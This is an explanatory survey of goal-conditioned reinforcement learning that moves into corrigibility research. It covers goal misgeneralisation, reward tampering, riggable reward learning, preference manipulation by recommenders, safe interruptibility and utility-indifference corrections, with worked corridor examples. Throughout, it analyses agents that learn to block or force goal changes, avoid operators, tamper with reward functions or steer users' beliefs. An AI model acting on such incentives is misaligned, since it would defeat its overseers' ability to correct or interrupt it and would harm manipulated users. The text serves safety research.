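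A simulated robot arm also learned to push a box, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The reward depended only on whether the object was close enough to the target. Relabelling was crucial to these results, and the agents did better with these pass-or-fail rewards than with the shaped rewards that Andrychowicz and colleagues tried. Lifting needed extra help, so half of its training episodes started with the box already in the gripper.

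The method requires a reward rule that can be recomputed for any goal, and a way to find a goal that a given state satisfies. It also fails if the goal changes how the environment behaves. For example, if a colleague opens doors for the robot only when it is heading for cell 3, a record relabelled "cell 0" shows a door opening when it would have stayed shut if the robot had been heading for cell 0.

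### Separating what happens from what it is worth

A universal value function relies on a network to estimate correctly for new goals. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced part of that estimate with a calculation. They assume that the reward on each step is a weighted sum of measurable features,

reward = φ · w

where φ lists the features of the step and w lists how much the current goal values each one. The features might be the numbers of books and tools the warehouse robot delivers on that step. The weights don't change during a run, so they can come outside the sum of discounted rewards:

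Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

Here ψ, the successor features, is the expected discounted count of each feature after taking action a and then following a given policy. It satisfies a Bellman equation with features in place of rewards, so any temporal-difference algorithm can learn it, as *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) notes. When the goal changes, the agent can immediately compute the new value of each old policy by multiplying the stored counts by the new weights.

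The robot can know the value of its old policies without having the best new one. Suppose it has learned one policy for orders in which only books have value and another for orders in which only tools have value.

| Policy | Expected books, tools | Weights (1, 0) | Weights (0, 1) | Weights (0.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned for books | 4, 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Learned for tools | 2, 5 | 2 | 5 | 3.2 |
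| Never learned | 3.5, 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

With weights (0.6, 0.4), the better of the learned policies scores 3.2, but a balanced policy would score 3.5. The robot never learned the balanced policy because it was not the best for either training goal. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced policy is the best of the three when the weight on books is between 0.5 and about 0.83.

The robot can use generalised policy improvement to choose an action in each state, rather than following one stored policy for the whole run. This method compares the values of every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. Barreto and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is at least as good as each stored policy if the values are exact. It may beat 3.2 by switching between policies, but the theorem doesn't guarantee 3.5. If the estimates are wrong by up to ε, the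 resulting policy's value could fall below that of the best stored policy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

A second theorem limits how far the result can fall short of the best policy for the new goal:

shortfall ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × [largest feature size × distance to the nearest trained weights + ε]

The nearest trained weights here are (1, 0), 0.57 away from the new goal. With γ = 0.9, exact values and a feature size of at most 1, the theorem's limit on the shortfall is about 11.3, more than three times the balanced policy's entire score. Guaranteeing a shortfall below 0.35 would require a training goal within 0.0175 of the new one. The theorem supports the idea that similar goals help, but it guarantees little unless the goals are very close.

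The experiments were more encouraging. In the first, an agent moved through four rooms collecting three kinds of objects, whose rewards changed every 20,000 steps to create a new task, for 250 tasks in total. Successor features earned more than twice the average return of a method that reused old policies, which in turn earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. In the second, a simulated arm trained on four target positions also improved on eight it had never trained on. However, the designers had used the distances to all 12 targets as its features, so it already had the measurements needed to reach the eight unseen ones.

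No choice of weights can express a goal that the features leave out. If φ records only positions, the robot cannot calculate the value of delivering the parcel. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantees to rewards that are not exact weighted sums of the features, which helps when a weighted sum comes close to the new goal's reward.

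#### Shaping with several objectives

A designer may want to speed up training without first choosing how to weight the objectives. Mannion, Devlin and Mason (2017) proved in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that potential-based shaping leaves the true Pareto front unchanged, with one agent or several. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes where improving one objective means doing worse on another.

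For a single agent, the earlier proof applies to each objective separately, so each return falls only by its starting potential. With starting potentials of 1 for books and 2 for tools, the three outcomes in the table become (3, −1), (1, 3) and (2.5, 1.5). At weights of (0.6, 0.4), the weighted return of each outcome falls by 1.4, so the trade-offs between them don't change.

### A correct reward and a different goal

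A network can receive the right reward throughout training and still learn to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines this problem by two conditions. In a new situation, the agent still has the abilities it needs for the intended goal, but its behaviour fits a different goal that would also have earned high reward in training. An agent that runs into walls because it has lost those abilities does not meet the first condition.

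Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun levels where the coin, the only source of reward, was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of those levels greatly reduced the failure.

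The actor and the critic had learned different wrong goals. The critic's value estimates were high at the end wall, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on them. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent went through it in all 114 cases, leaving the place where the critic's estimates were highest. Correcting a critic's values therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy will generalise in the same way.

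An agent can fail like this even when its inputs contain evidence that it is wrong. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order, alongside an expert that visited them correctly. The agent received its past reward as an input, but when they replaced the expert with a partner that used a wrong order, it kept following the partner even as it accumulated penalties. During training, following the expert had always worked, so the agent had never needed to respond to a penalty by trying another order.

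Later work looked for remedies other than moving the coin during training. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent generalised to the coin after it continued learning on the test levels without reward information. This approach requires access to the new situations before the agent's behaviour in them matters.

### What earlier training goals leave behind

Designers often change a network's objective by retraining it with a new reward. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what remains of the first goal after retraining.

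Brown and Young trained agents that saw an 8 × 8 maze from above and had to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. The reward was +1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step, with a limit of 200 steps. They trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of each agent on a second object, which gave 108 agents in all. Another 190 agents had a second, worthless object in the maze during training. Each training round lasted 3 million steps.

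Brown and Young then put two objects in the maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that had never been a goal, and ran 100 episodes for each pair. Although training had not specified which of two unfamiliar objects to prefer, the choices were largely consistent. When Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, the scores correctly predicted 89.7% of choices in pairs left out of the fitting, excluding near ties.

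Averaging the scores over objects that share a feature showed several patterns.

- Shape usually influenced choices more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest.
- Features of the first goal kept their appeal. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds.
- A feature shared by both goals became more attractive, and the new feature of the second goal gained less. After a red diamond, training on a red cross mostly strengthened the preference for red.
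- When the goals shared a feature, reversing their order could change the final preferences considerably. Without a shared feature, order had no strong effect.

#### A model of the carry-over

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call latent policy gradients. In this model, each agent has ten hidden numbers, which determine the value of each colour and shape. An object's value is the sum of its colour and shape values, and training raises the current goal's value until it reaches a fixed level.

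In a simplified version, every feature starts at zero, all features learn equally fast and the fixed level is 2. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. A red cross is then already worth 1, so the second round adds only 1 more, split equally between red and cross.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
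| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The second row reproduces the persistence of diamond, the strengthening of red and the weak gain for cross. The old goal, a red diamond, is now worth 2.5 and the new goal only 2, so an agent facing both goes to the diamond more often. The maze never contained a diamond during the second round, so the agent could earn full reward without giving up its old preference.

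In the full model, features can be learned at different speeds and can affect one another. The model has 57 free parameters in total for all 298 agents. The table compares its prediction error (KL divergence from the observed choices) with that of simpler versions.

| Model | Error, all agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of training | 0.153 | 0.202 |
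| Features do not affect one another | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last goal | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal chance of every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Leaving out the first goal makes the predictions much worse, which is good evidence that it matters. Leaving out the order barely changes them overall, so the order effects, though real, explain little of the total variation. The full model predicted the preferred object in 88% of clear cases, or 79% when Brown and Young excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

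The study used one kind of network, one learning algorithm and one type of maze, and trained each agent only once. The preference for shape probably comes from the network, since earlier work found the same bias in image classifiers of this type. The agents had no input that named the goal. Such an input might help them stop pursuing an old goal, but only if using it increased their reward during training.

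### What breadth of training secures

Training on varied goals and situations rules out a wrong goal only if pursuing it earns the agent less reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the intended goal conflicts with a proxy goal in a fraction α of training levels. A policy that pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its average return is within α of the best possible. If α is 1% and training stops within 2% of the optimum, it may stop at that policy. The theorem doesn't give the probability of this, which depends on what the network learns most easily.

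In maze experiments, ordinary training on random levels taught the intended goal in two tasks only when about 10% of levels contained conflicts. A third task needed about 1%. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun may therefore not be enough in other tasks.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried choosing levels by regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best return possible in that level. An agent that ignores the intended goal has high regret wherever the goals conflict, so the procedure selects those levels more often. In theory, a policy trained to within ε of the optimum on this objective falls at most ε short of the best on any mixture of the available levels. In practice, the strongest version learned the intended goal even when only 0.001% of the original levels contained a conflict, but it used the exact value of the best possible return. When the same method estimated that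 return in a task with keys and chests, it did worse than ordinary random training.

The guarantee holds only for levels that the procedure can generate, and only if the reward is correct in the rare ones. If no available level distinguishes the two goals, the procedure cannot select one that does.

The same holds for goals given by name. Suppose the warehouse lights up each destination whenever the dispatcher names it. A robot trained on a thousand destinations can ignore the name and follow the light without losing any reward. If the destination also stays fixed throughout each training run, a robot with memory can learn to keep following the first name it receives in a run. Adding more destinations would not expose that rule, but changing the destination halfway through some runs would. The maze results suggest that a few such runs may not be enough.

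## Goal changes that the agent can influence

If a robot's route affects whether its destination changes, the value target has to specify which goal to use for scoring rewards after a change. That choice determines whether training teaches the robot to cause the change, prevent it or do neither.

### A corridor where the goal may change

Suppose a supervisor watches cell 1 of the corridor and, when the agent arrives there, changes its goal with probability 0.5. The old goal gives a reward of 10 for reaching cell 3. The new goal gives 20 for reaching another exit, also two moves from cell 1, and an agent with the new goal goes there. Each exit gives no reward under the other goal. In cell 0, the agent can first use a step to block the change or make it certain. The table shows the value of each plan from cell 0, with γ = 0.9.

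| How the target values the future | Go straight | Block the change first | Make the change certain first |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the old goal, expecting the agent to follow the new one after a change | 4.05 | 7.29 | 0 |
| By whichever goal is in force | 12.15 | 7.29 | 14.58 |
| By the old goal, as if it will persist | 8.1 | 7.29 | 7.29 |

In the first row, going straight earns 8.1 if the goal stays the same and nothing if it changes, which averages 4.05. Blocking the change delays the agent by one step but guarantees 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, so training teaches the agent to block it. In the second row, going straight earns 12.15 on average, the mean of 8.1 and 16.2, and the agent does better by making the change certain. In the third row, both detours only waste a step, so the agent goes straight and accepts whatever the supervisor decides.

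The incentive in the second row depends on the new goal's reward. If that reward is below 8, the agent blocks the change, and if it is above 12.5, the agent makes the change certain. Between those values the agent goes straight, so a designer who tested only goals with similar rewards would see no interference.

Each row corresponds to a one-step target for the move into cell 1. The first row comes from SARSA with the old goal, which uses the action the agent actually takes next. That action is a step towards the new exit and has no value under the old goal. The second row comes from taking the highest Q value under the new goal. The third comes from Q-learning with the old goal on both sides of the update, as in the previous section.

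Only the third row removes the incentive to interfere, and it relies on a false forecast, since the agent expects 8.1 for going straight even though it will end up at the other exit half the time. The agent therefore won't pick up a tool that only the new goal requires, and it has no reason to protect the supervisor's ability to change the goal. If a shortcut through the supervisor's wiring saved one move, the agent would take it, because 9 is more than 8.1.

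### When the goal is a person's preferences

In the corridor, the designer wants the agent to follow the new goal after a change. It is less clear which goal the agent should follow when the goal comes from a person's preferences and the system can alter them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this situation with a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process. The model includes a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects how they judge the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and an action can change both the environment's state and θ.

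Adding θ to the state does not settle which θ should judge each step. Two simple answers are

real-time reward = R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₁(step 1) + R_θ₂(step 2) + …

initial reward = R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₀(step 1) + R_θ₀(step 2) + …

The real-time sum uses the preferences in force at each step, and the initial sum uses the starting preferences throughout.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially dislikes such content and rates the first exposure at −100. That exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. The real-time objective adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step. If doing nothing scores 0, showing him conspiracy theories at every step totals 0 over two steps, 100 over three and 800 over ten, so the best policy for any horizon longer than two steps turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.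 Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly use this objective, because they record each click as the user makes it.

The initial objective protects Bob only if he is not yet a conspiracy theorist. If he already is one, the best policy keeps him that way and draws him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob for his preferences again may not help, since he may ask for more of the same.

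Optimizing for a person's initial preferences can also change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. A system that serves this ambition motivates him to become one, but he then dislikes being a poet and rates each further step at −10. The system keeps encouraging him because his original preferences still determine the score.

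#### The role of the horizon

Carroll and colleagues define a policy as influencing a person if the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. With a longer horizon, the agent can learn kinds of influence that take more steps, and it has more time to make up for any reward it loses by influencing the person.

In a class of cases with two reward functions and one irreversible change between them, influence is provably optimal for every sufficiently long horizon if the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best without it. This is because the change causes a limited loss of reward, while the gain recurs on every step.

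A short horizon can instead hide the harm that influence does later. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so one-step training favours it, while training with a longer horizon may not. MONA's one-step training would not credit the agent for Bob's later ratings of +100, but it could still reinforce clickbait if the overseer approved of whatever got a click.

#### Eight objectives compared

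Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to choose whose judgement counts, and found a serious fault in each.

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Favours making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Gives no weight to earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Lock-in, and influence of the kind Derek suffers |
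| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had if the system did nothing | Can still favour influence, as with Derek |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, with no influence allowed | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's at that step, with a one-step horizon | Clickbait, and weaker performance |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it, and it can still favour influence |
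| ParetoUD | All the sets the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward is the most permissive objective. Even with a one-step horizon, it favours showing Bob a conspiracy theory, because Bob does the judging after he has seen it. Carroll and colleagues consider standard RLHF for language models similar to this objective, since people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

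The paper's own proposal, ParetoUD, accepts a policy only if it scores at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person could have. It then picks an acceptable policy that no other acceptable policy improves on. Bob's two reward functions conflict so strongly that only inaction qualifies.

These examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. They also assume that the designer knows how preferences change, which favors the objectives. The strongest argument against the objectives is that the same numbers can describe different situations. Suppose the action is a hard exercise session, which a person hates at first and later values. The ratings could again be −100 and then +100, yet many people would welcome this influence. No objective that uses only the numbers can permit the exercise and forbid the conspiracy theories.

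### Optimising the current reward function

In many systems, the reward comes from a program that people can update. A capable agent might rewrite the program or avoid the update. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a gridworld where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two numbers, each +1 or −1, set the reward for a diamond and for a rock, and the agent can flip either number by standing on its tile. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, but the program starts out rewarding rocks instead. The program receives the correct numbers when the agent visits the user's tile.

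An ordinary agent maximises the rewards it will receive, whatever program produces them. Its best plan is to set both numbers to +1 and collect everything. The remedy that Everitt and colleagues analyse, which they trace to work by Schmidhuber, changes which reward function scores the future. If Θₖ is the setting of the reward function at step k, the two objectives at that step are

ordinary: R(sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …

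current reward function: R(sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

Flipping a number no longer improves the score, because the new setting does not appear in the second sum. But future states also depend on what the agent does after a change, and an agent can plan for this or ignore it.

An agent that plans for its own later change foresees that it would stop collecting rocks if the user corrected it, so it avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that ignores this change plans as if it will always act on its current reward function, so it has no reason to avoid the user. It receives the correction and then collects diamonds. The two agents correspond to the first and third rows of the corridor table. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants of SARSA may naturally plan for change, while off-policy methods such as Q-learning may naturally ignore it. This suggestion matches the corridor targets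 when the old goal is used for scoring.

Which agent is better depends on what causes the goal to change. If a faulty sensor in cell 1 scrambled the goal, the designer would want the agent to avoid that cell. The planning agent does this, but the agent that ignores change would enter the cell. The agent that ignores change can also undo its own work, for example by pushing rocks into the goal area and then taking them out after its goal is corrected.

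#### The conditions behind the result

The agent that ignores change has no incentive to influence its reward function if two conditions hold. The reward function must not directly affect anything in the world, and the reward for a state must not depend on what the reward function is at the time. The colleague from the previous section breaks the first condition by opening doors only for a robot heading to cell 3. A robot heading to cell 0 could get a door opened by changing its goal to cell 3, and it would ignore that it would then go to cell 3.

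Everitt and colleagues prove that the planning agent's only incentive concerning the reward function is to preserve it. The proof also assumes that the reward function provides no information about how the world works. If it did, the agent might provoke an update to learn something from the user's reaction.

These proofs use the same kind of causal diagram as MONA's, and they also don't cover what goals a trained network learns.

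### Learning the reward while acting on it

An agent that ignores future corrections cannot prepare for them. Designers can instead have the agent treat feedback as evidence about a reward function it does not yet know. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) show in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* that this can itself give the agent an incentive to interfere with the learning process, because its actions may affect what it learns.

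In one example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a reward function. The banker function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor function gives 1, because banking is easier to do well in. The child maximises the expected reward under whichever function it adopts. How much the child can influence which function that is depends on what each parent would say.

Suppose a child learns its reward function by asking one parent which career to pursue. If both parents would give the same answer, the choice of parent doesn't affect the reward function. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process uninfluenceable, meaning that the reward function depends only on the environment and not on the agent's actions. If the mother would certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses its own reward function by choosing whom to ask. This process is riggable,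 because the expected reward function depends on the policy.

An unriggable process can still be open to manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its reward is 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward, so that it earns 1 when its own side loses. Either way, the goal is a white victory with probability 0.5, so the expected reward function does not change. The agent still reverses the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

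#### Sacrificing reward for certain

Riggable learning can make an agent choose an action that is worse under every reward function it might have. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both careers. The child still asks her, because it gets 10 − 1 = 9 by doing so and only 1 by asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal policy never makes this sacrifice if the learning process is unriggable. They also prove that every riggable process leads to such a sacrifice under some relabelling of its reward functions.

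They tested the idea with Q-learning in a 4 × 3 grid, running each set-up 1,000 times. Money is one step from the start in one direction, and a stethoscope is one step in the other. The father is one step away and the mother is two steps away. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1, and an agent that asks neither parent treats both careers as equally likely. The standard agent learns from whichever parent it asks first. The counterfactual agent optimises the reward function it would have learned by following a fixed policy of going to the mother. The mother's answer also defines the correct reward.

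| What the parents would say | Standard agent's own estimate | Standard agent's correct reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but walks to her and back because its reward function changes only when it hears the answer. In the second, it avoids both parents and takes the money, since asking would replace a half share of 10 with a reward of 1. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer, though his answer is wrong half the time by the mother's standard.

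The counterfactual method works for any learning process. Armstrong and colleagues compare it to telling an agent to maximise the reward that people would have written in an envelope an hour from now if they had never switched the agent on. The agent could write its own message, but that would not change what people would have written.

Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so a designer who wants to avoid rigging has to settle a great deal in advance. Everitt and colleagues add that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction if people would not have made it under the fixed policy. Such an agent may also have a strong enough incentive to get information that it uses unacceptable means, such as interrogating the user by force.

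### Interruptions that leave the goal unchanged

People also override agents without wanting to change the agents' goals, for instance to stop a robot before it hits someone. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, an operator shuts the robot down outside and carries it in. The robot can learn from this to stay indoors, although the operator never meant to change the task.

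Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as would be best if it were never interrupted again. They first make each interruption replace the agent's action, so that the learner records the substituted action as if the agent had chosen it. Whether this makes the agent safely interruptible depends on the value target.

Suppose the goal in the corridor is fixed again, but cell 1 has a side exit that gives 8. In cell 2, an operator forces the agent to move left half the time. Q-learning's target for moving from cell 1 to cell 2 uses the value of the best next action, so it stays at 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the agent learns to walk on to cell 3. SARSA's target uses the value of the actual next action, which half the time is the forced move left. That move is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 because it leads back to the side exit. The target averages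 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7.2) = 7.74, which is less than 8, so the agent learns to take the side exit and avoid the operator.

SARSA needs only a small change to keep interruptions from affecting its target. The target can use an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action forced by the interruption.

#### Enough exploration

Constant interruptions could also prevent the exploration that Q-learning needs to converge. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent sometimes ignore a pressed button. In one version, on the nth visit to a state, the agent explores with probability c/√n and obeys an interruption with probability 1 − c′/√n, for constants c and c′ between 0 and 1. The probability that it both ignores the button and explores is cc′/n. The sum of these probabilities over all visits grows without limit, so the agent tries every action infinitely often.

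With both constants at 1, the agent ignores 10% of interruptions on its 100th visit to a state and 1% on its 10,000th. Those rates would be hard to accept for an emergency stop. They assume the worst case, in which an operator tries to interrupt at every step. If interruptions were less frequent, the agent could become more reliable at obeying them sooner.

#### Keeping the interruption out of the state

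The result also depends on whether the agent can observe the override. If it can, cell 2 becomes two states. In the overridden state, the agent always moves left, so it never learns that moving right is worth 10. If the value of moving right starts at zero, the Q-learning target for entering cell 2 averages 7.74, the same as with SARSA, and the agent takes the side exit. Occasionally ignoring the override would correct this, but only after enough visits.

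More exploration does not help if the interruption changes what an action leads to. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a test of this kind. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step, with a limit of 100 steps. On the way, it has to cross a cell that has a 50% chance of trapping it until the episode ends. It can prevent this interruption by taking a longer path over a button.

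If the direct path takes 6 steps and the path over the button takes 12, going straight averages 0.5 × 44 + 0.5 × (−100) = −28, while pressing the button earns 38. The safety measure, which the agent never receives, counts only episodes without an interruption. Going straight scores 44 on that measure, so an agent that disregards the trap does best. Q-learning would not disregard it, because its targets include transitions in which a trapped agent stays in place whatever action it picks. Leike and colleagues tested two deep reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, on a set of environments including this one. Both did poorly on the hidden safety measures, as expected for agents with no mechanism for handling such problems.

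An agent can also learn to influence when other agents are interrupted. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, but he is afraid to when Bob's car is very close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely. Nobody ever overrides Bob's car, so making its own interruptions safe would not solve the problem.

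El Mhamdi and colleagues require that interruptions leave each update unchanged, given the state, the action and the current estimates. Q-learners meet this condition if they observe every agent's actions, but not if they observe only their own. Suppose two agents that observe only their own actions each receive a reward of 1 when their actions match, and the second currently prefers action 1 but explores 20% of the time. The first agent's action 0 then succeeds 10% of the time. If an operator forces the second agent to take action 1 in 90% of steps, action 0 succeeds only 1% of the time, and the first agent cannot tell why.

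El Mhamdi and colleagues propose telling every agent when any agent has been interrupted and dropping those steps from training. They prove that this works when an interruption affects only the choice of action. In other circumstances, dropping steps can mislead the learner. For example, if training discarded every move into a certain cell, the agent would learn that it could never get there. Their proofs cover values stored in tables, and they warn that a neural network might overfit to the states that interruptions push agents into.

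Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, treats the problem as part of corrigibility, the broader aim of building an advanced agent that lets its creators correct what they see as their mistakes. Correcting the agent's goal is harder than overriding a move because the agent must receive the new goal as an input to follow it, which makes the change part of the next state. In the corridor with the supervisor, a Q-learning target that uses the new goal includes the full value of the change, and this value makes forcing the change worth 14.58.

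## Making an agent indifferent to changes of its goal

In the corridor with a supervisor, forcing the goal change was worth 14.58 because the new exit gives 20 and the old one 10. Alex Turner argued in 2021 that no fixed reward can, in general, make an agent neither cause nor prevent a change of its goal. If the agent in the corridor can block or force the change without losing a step, it forces the change when the new exit gives more than 10, blocks it when the new exit gives less, and is indifferent only at exactly 10. A supervisor needs to be free to choose among many new goals, and these won't all be worth the same to the agent.

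One approach is utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010. It adds a correction to the agent's reward whenever its goal changes, so that the agent neither gains nor loses from the change. Soares and colleagues examined the idea in their 2015 paper on corrigibility.

### A correction at the moment of change

In a compensated target, the designer adds the old goal's value in the state the agent has reached and subtracts the new goal's value there:

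correction = V(next state, old goal) − V(next state, new goal)

target = r + γ[V(next state, new goal) + correction]

Cell 1 is worth 9 under the old goal and 0.9 × 20 = 18 under the new one, so the correction is 9 − 18 = −9. Going straight is then worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (18 − 9)) = 8.1, as it was before the supervisor arrived. Blocking or forcing the change only wastes a step. If the new goal were worth less than the old one, the correction would be positive. In the extreme case, shutdown, the agent earns nothing afterwards, so the correction is +9.

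| Correction in cell 1 | Go straight | Block the change first | Make the change certain first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.15 | 7.29 | 14.58 |
| Exact, −9 | 8.1 | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| Old value overestimated at 12, so −6 | 9.45 | 7.29 | 9.72 |
| Old value underestimated at 6, so −12 | 6.75 | 7.29 | 4.86 |

The second row has the same numbers as the earlier target, which scored the future by the old goal as if that goal would persist. That target relied on a false forecast. With the correction, the agent can correctly predict that it will end up at the other exit half the time and still have no reason to interfere with the goal change. It still has no reason to prepare for the new goal, because if a tool raised the new goal's value in cell 1, the subtraction would grow by the same amount.

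Potential-based shaping cannot make an agent indifferent to a change of its goal, because forcing the change would still be the best policy. The correction has to change how policies rank, so errors in it do not cancel out as errors in a shaping potential do.

### When the old value is inflated

The third row of the table shows the effect of such an error. Suppose the critic values cell 1 at 12 under the old goal instead of 9. An agent whose goal changes there receives a correction based on the 12, while an agent whose goal stays the same walks to the exit and collects rewards worth only 9. The change is therefore worth 3 more to the agent, so it uses a step to ensure that its goal changes. If the estimate is too low, the agent uses a step to block the change.

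Small errors do no harm in this example because each detour takes an extra step. Going straight remains the best plan as long as the estimate for cell 1 lies between 7.2 and 11.25. The less a detour reduces the agent's return, the narrower this range becomes. With γ = 0.99, waiting a step reduces the return by only 1%, and an error of about 2% in either direction is enough to make the agent interfere.

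More experience may not correct the estimate. Once the agent makes the change certain, it never again walks from cell 1 to the old exit under the old goal, so it stops collecting the rewards that would show 12 is too high.

A larger error can keep the agent from reaching any exit. Suppose the agent can switch between the old and new goals in cells 0 and 1, and the critic's only error is valuing cell 1 at 14 under the old goal. Switching to the new goal there gives a correction of 14 − 18 = −4. The agent then steps back to cell 0, where the value is 16.2 under the new goal and 8.1 under the old one. Switching back gives +8.1, or 7.29 after discounting. The round trip takes two steps and gains 3.29, so repeating it forever is worth 3.29/0.19 = 17.3, while switching once and walking to the new exit is worth only 14. With exact values, every such loop loses reward, because moving under a goal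 can never raise that goal's true discounted value.

### Training with the goal as an input

A designer could try to train indifference into a network instead of calculating it for each task. The actor and the critic both take the goal as an input. The designer changes the goal several times during training, while the network is still too weak to do much about it. At each change, the algorithm adds the correction as a baseline. The agent gets credit for what it would have achieved under the old goal, so any effort it spent on controlling its goal is wasted.

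With a one-step target, the new goal's value cancels out, leaving r + γV(next state, old goal). This is the earlier rule of using the old goal on both sides of the update. This rule also removes the incentive in the third row of the table. An inflated estimate of 12 gives the move into cell 1 a target of 10.8 whether or not the goal changes, so the agent gains nothing by forcing the change.

The inflated value matters when a target includes actual rewards received after the change, as Monte Carlo and long n-step targets do. A run with no change then contributes the true 10 from the exit, while a run with a change contributes the critic's estimate. Many methods for training language models use whole-run returns, so a baseline added to them would be vulnerable to this problem.

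Another objection is that an agent trained not to resist changes among its training goals may still resist changes involving goals it never saw in training. Adding more goals helps only if the network learns the general rule "do not try to control the goal" rather than a separate habit for each one. Supporters can reply that the general rule is simpler, so a varied enough set of goals should teach it. That is a guess about what is easy for networks to learn, and the earlier experiments on goal misgeneralisation give some reason to doubt it. The critic's estimates are also least reliable for unfamiliar goals, so an inflated baseline is most likely there.

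### The corrigibility transformation

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) presents a method that turns an existing goal into one that accepts updates. The method removes the new goal's value from the calculation altogether.

1. With every action, the agent also chooses whether to accept or refuse any goal update that arrives during it. Refusing costs nothing.
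2. A critic predicts the Q value of each action under the original goal, assuming that the agent refuses updates and keeps pursuing that goal.
3. This prediction becomes the reward for the action, whether the agent accepts or refuses.
4. Choosing to accept earns a small bonus, δ.
5. The discount factor is 0, and the agent receives the reward after choosing the action but before carrying it out.

The new reward is therefore

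Q(state, action with refusal) + δ if the agent accepts

The table shows how this applies to the corridor with δ = 1. The middle column gives values calculated using the old goal throughout, assuming that the agent follows the new goal after a change.

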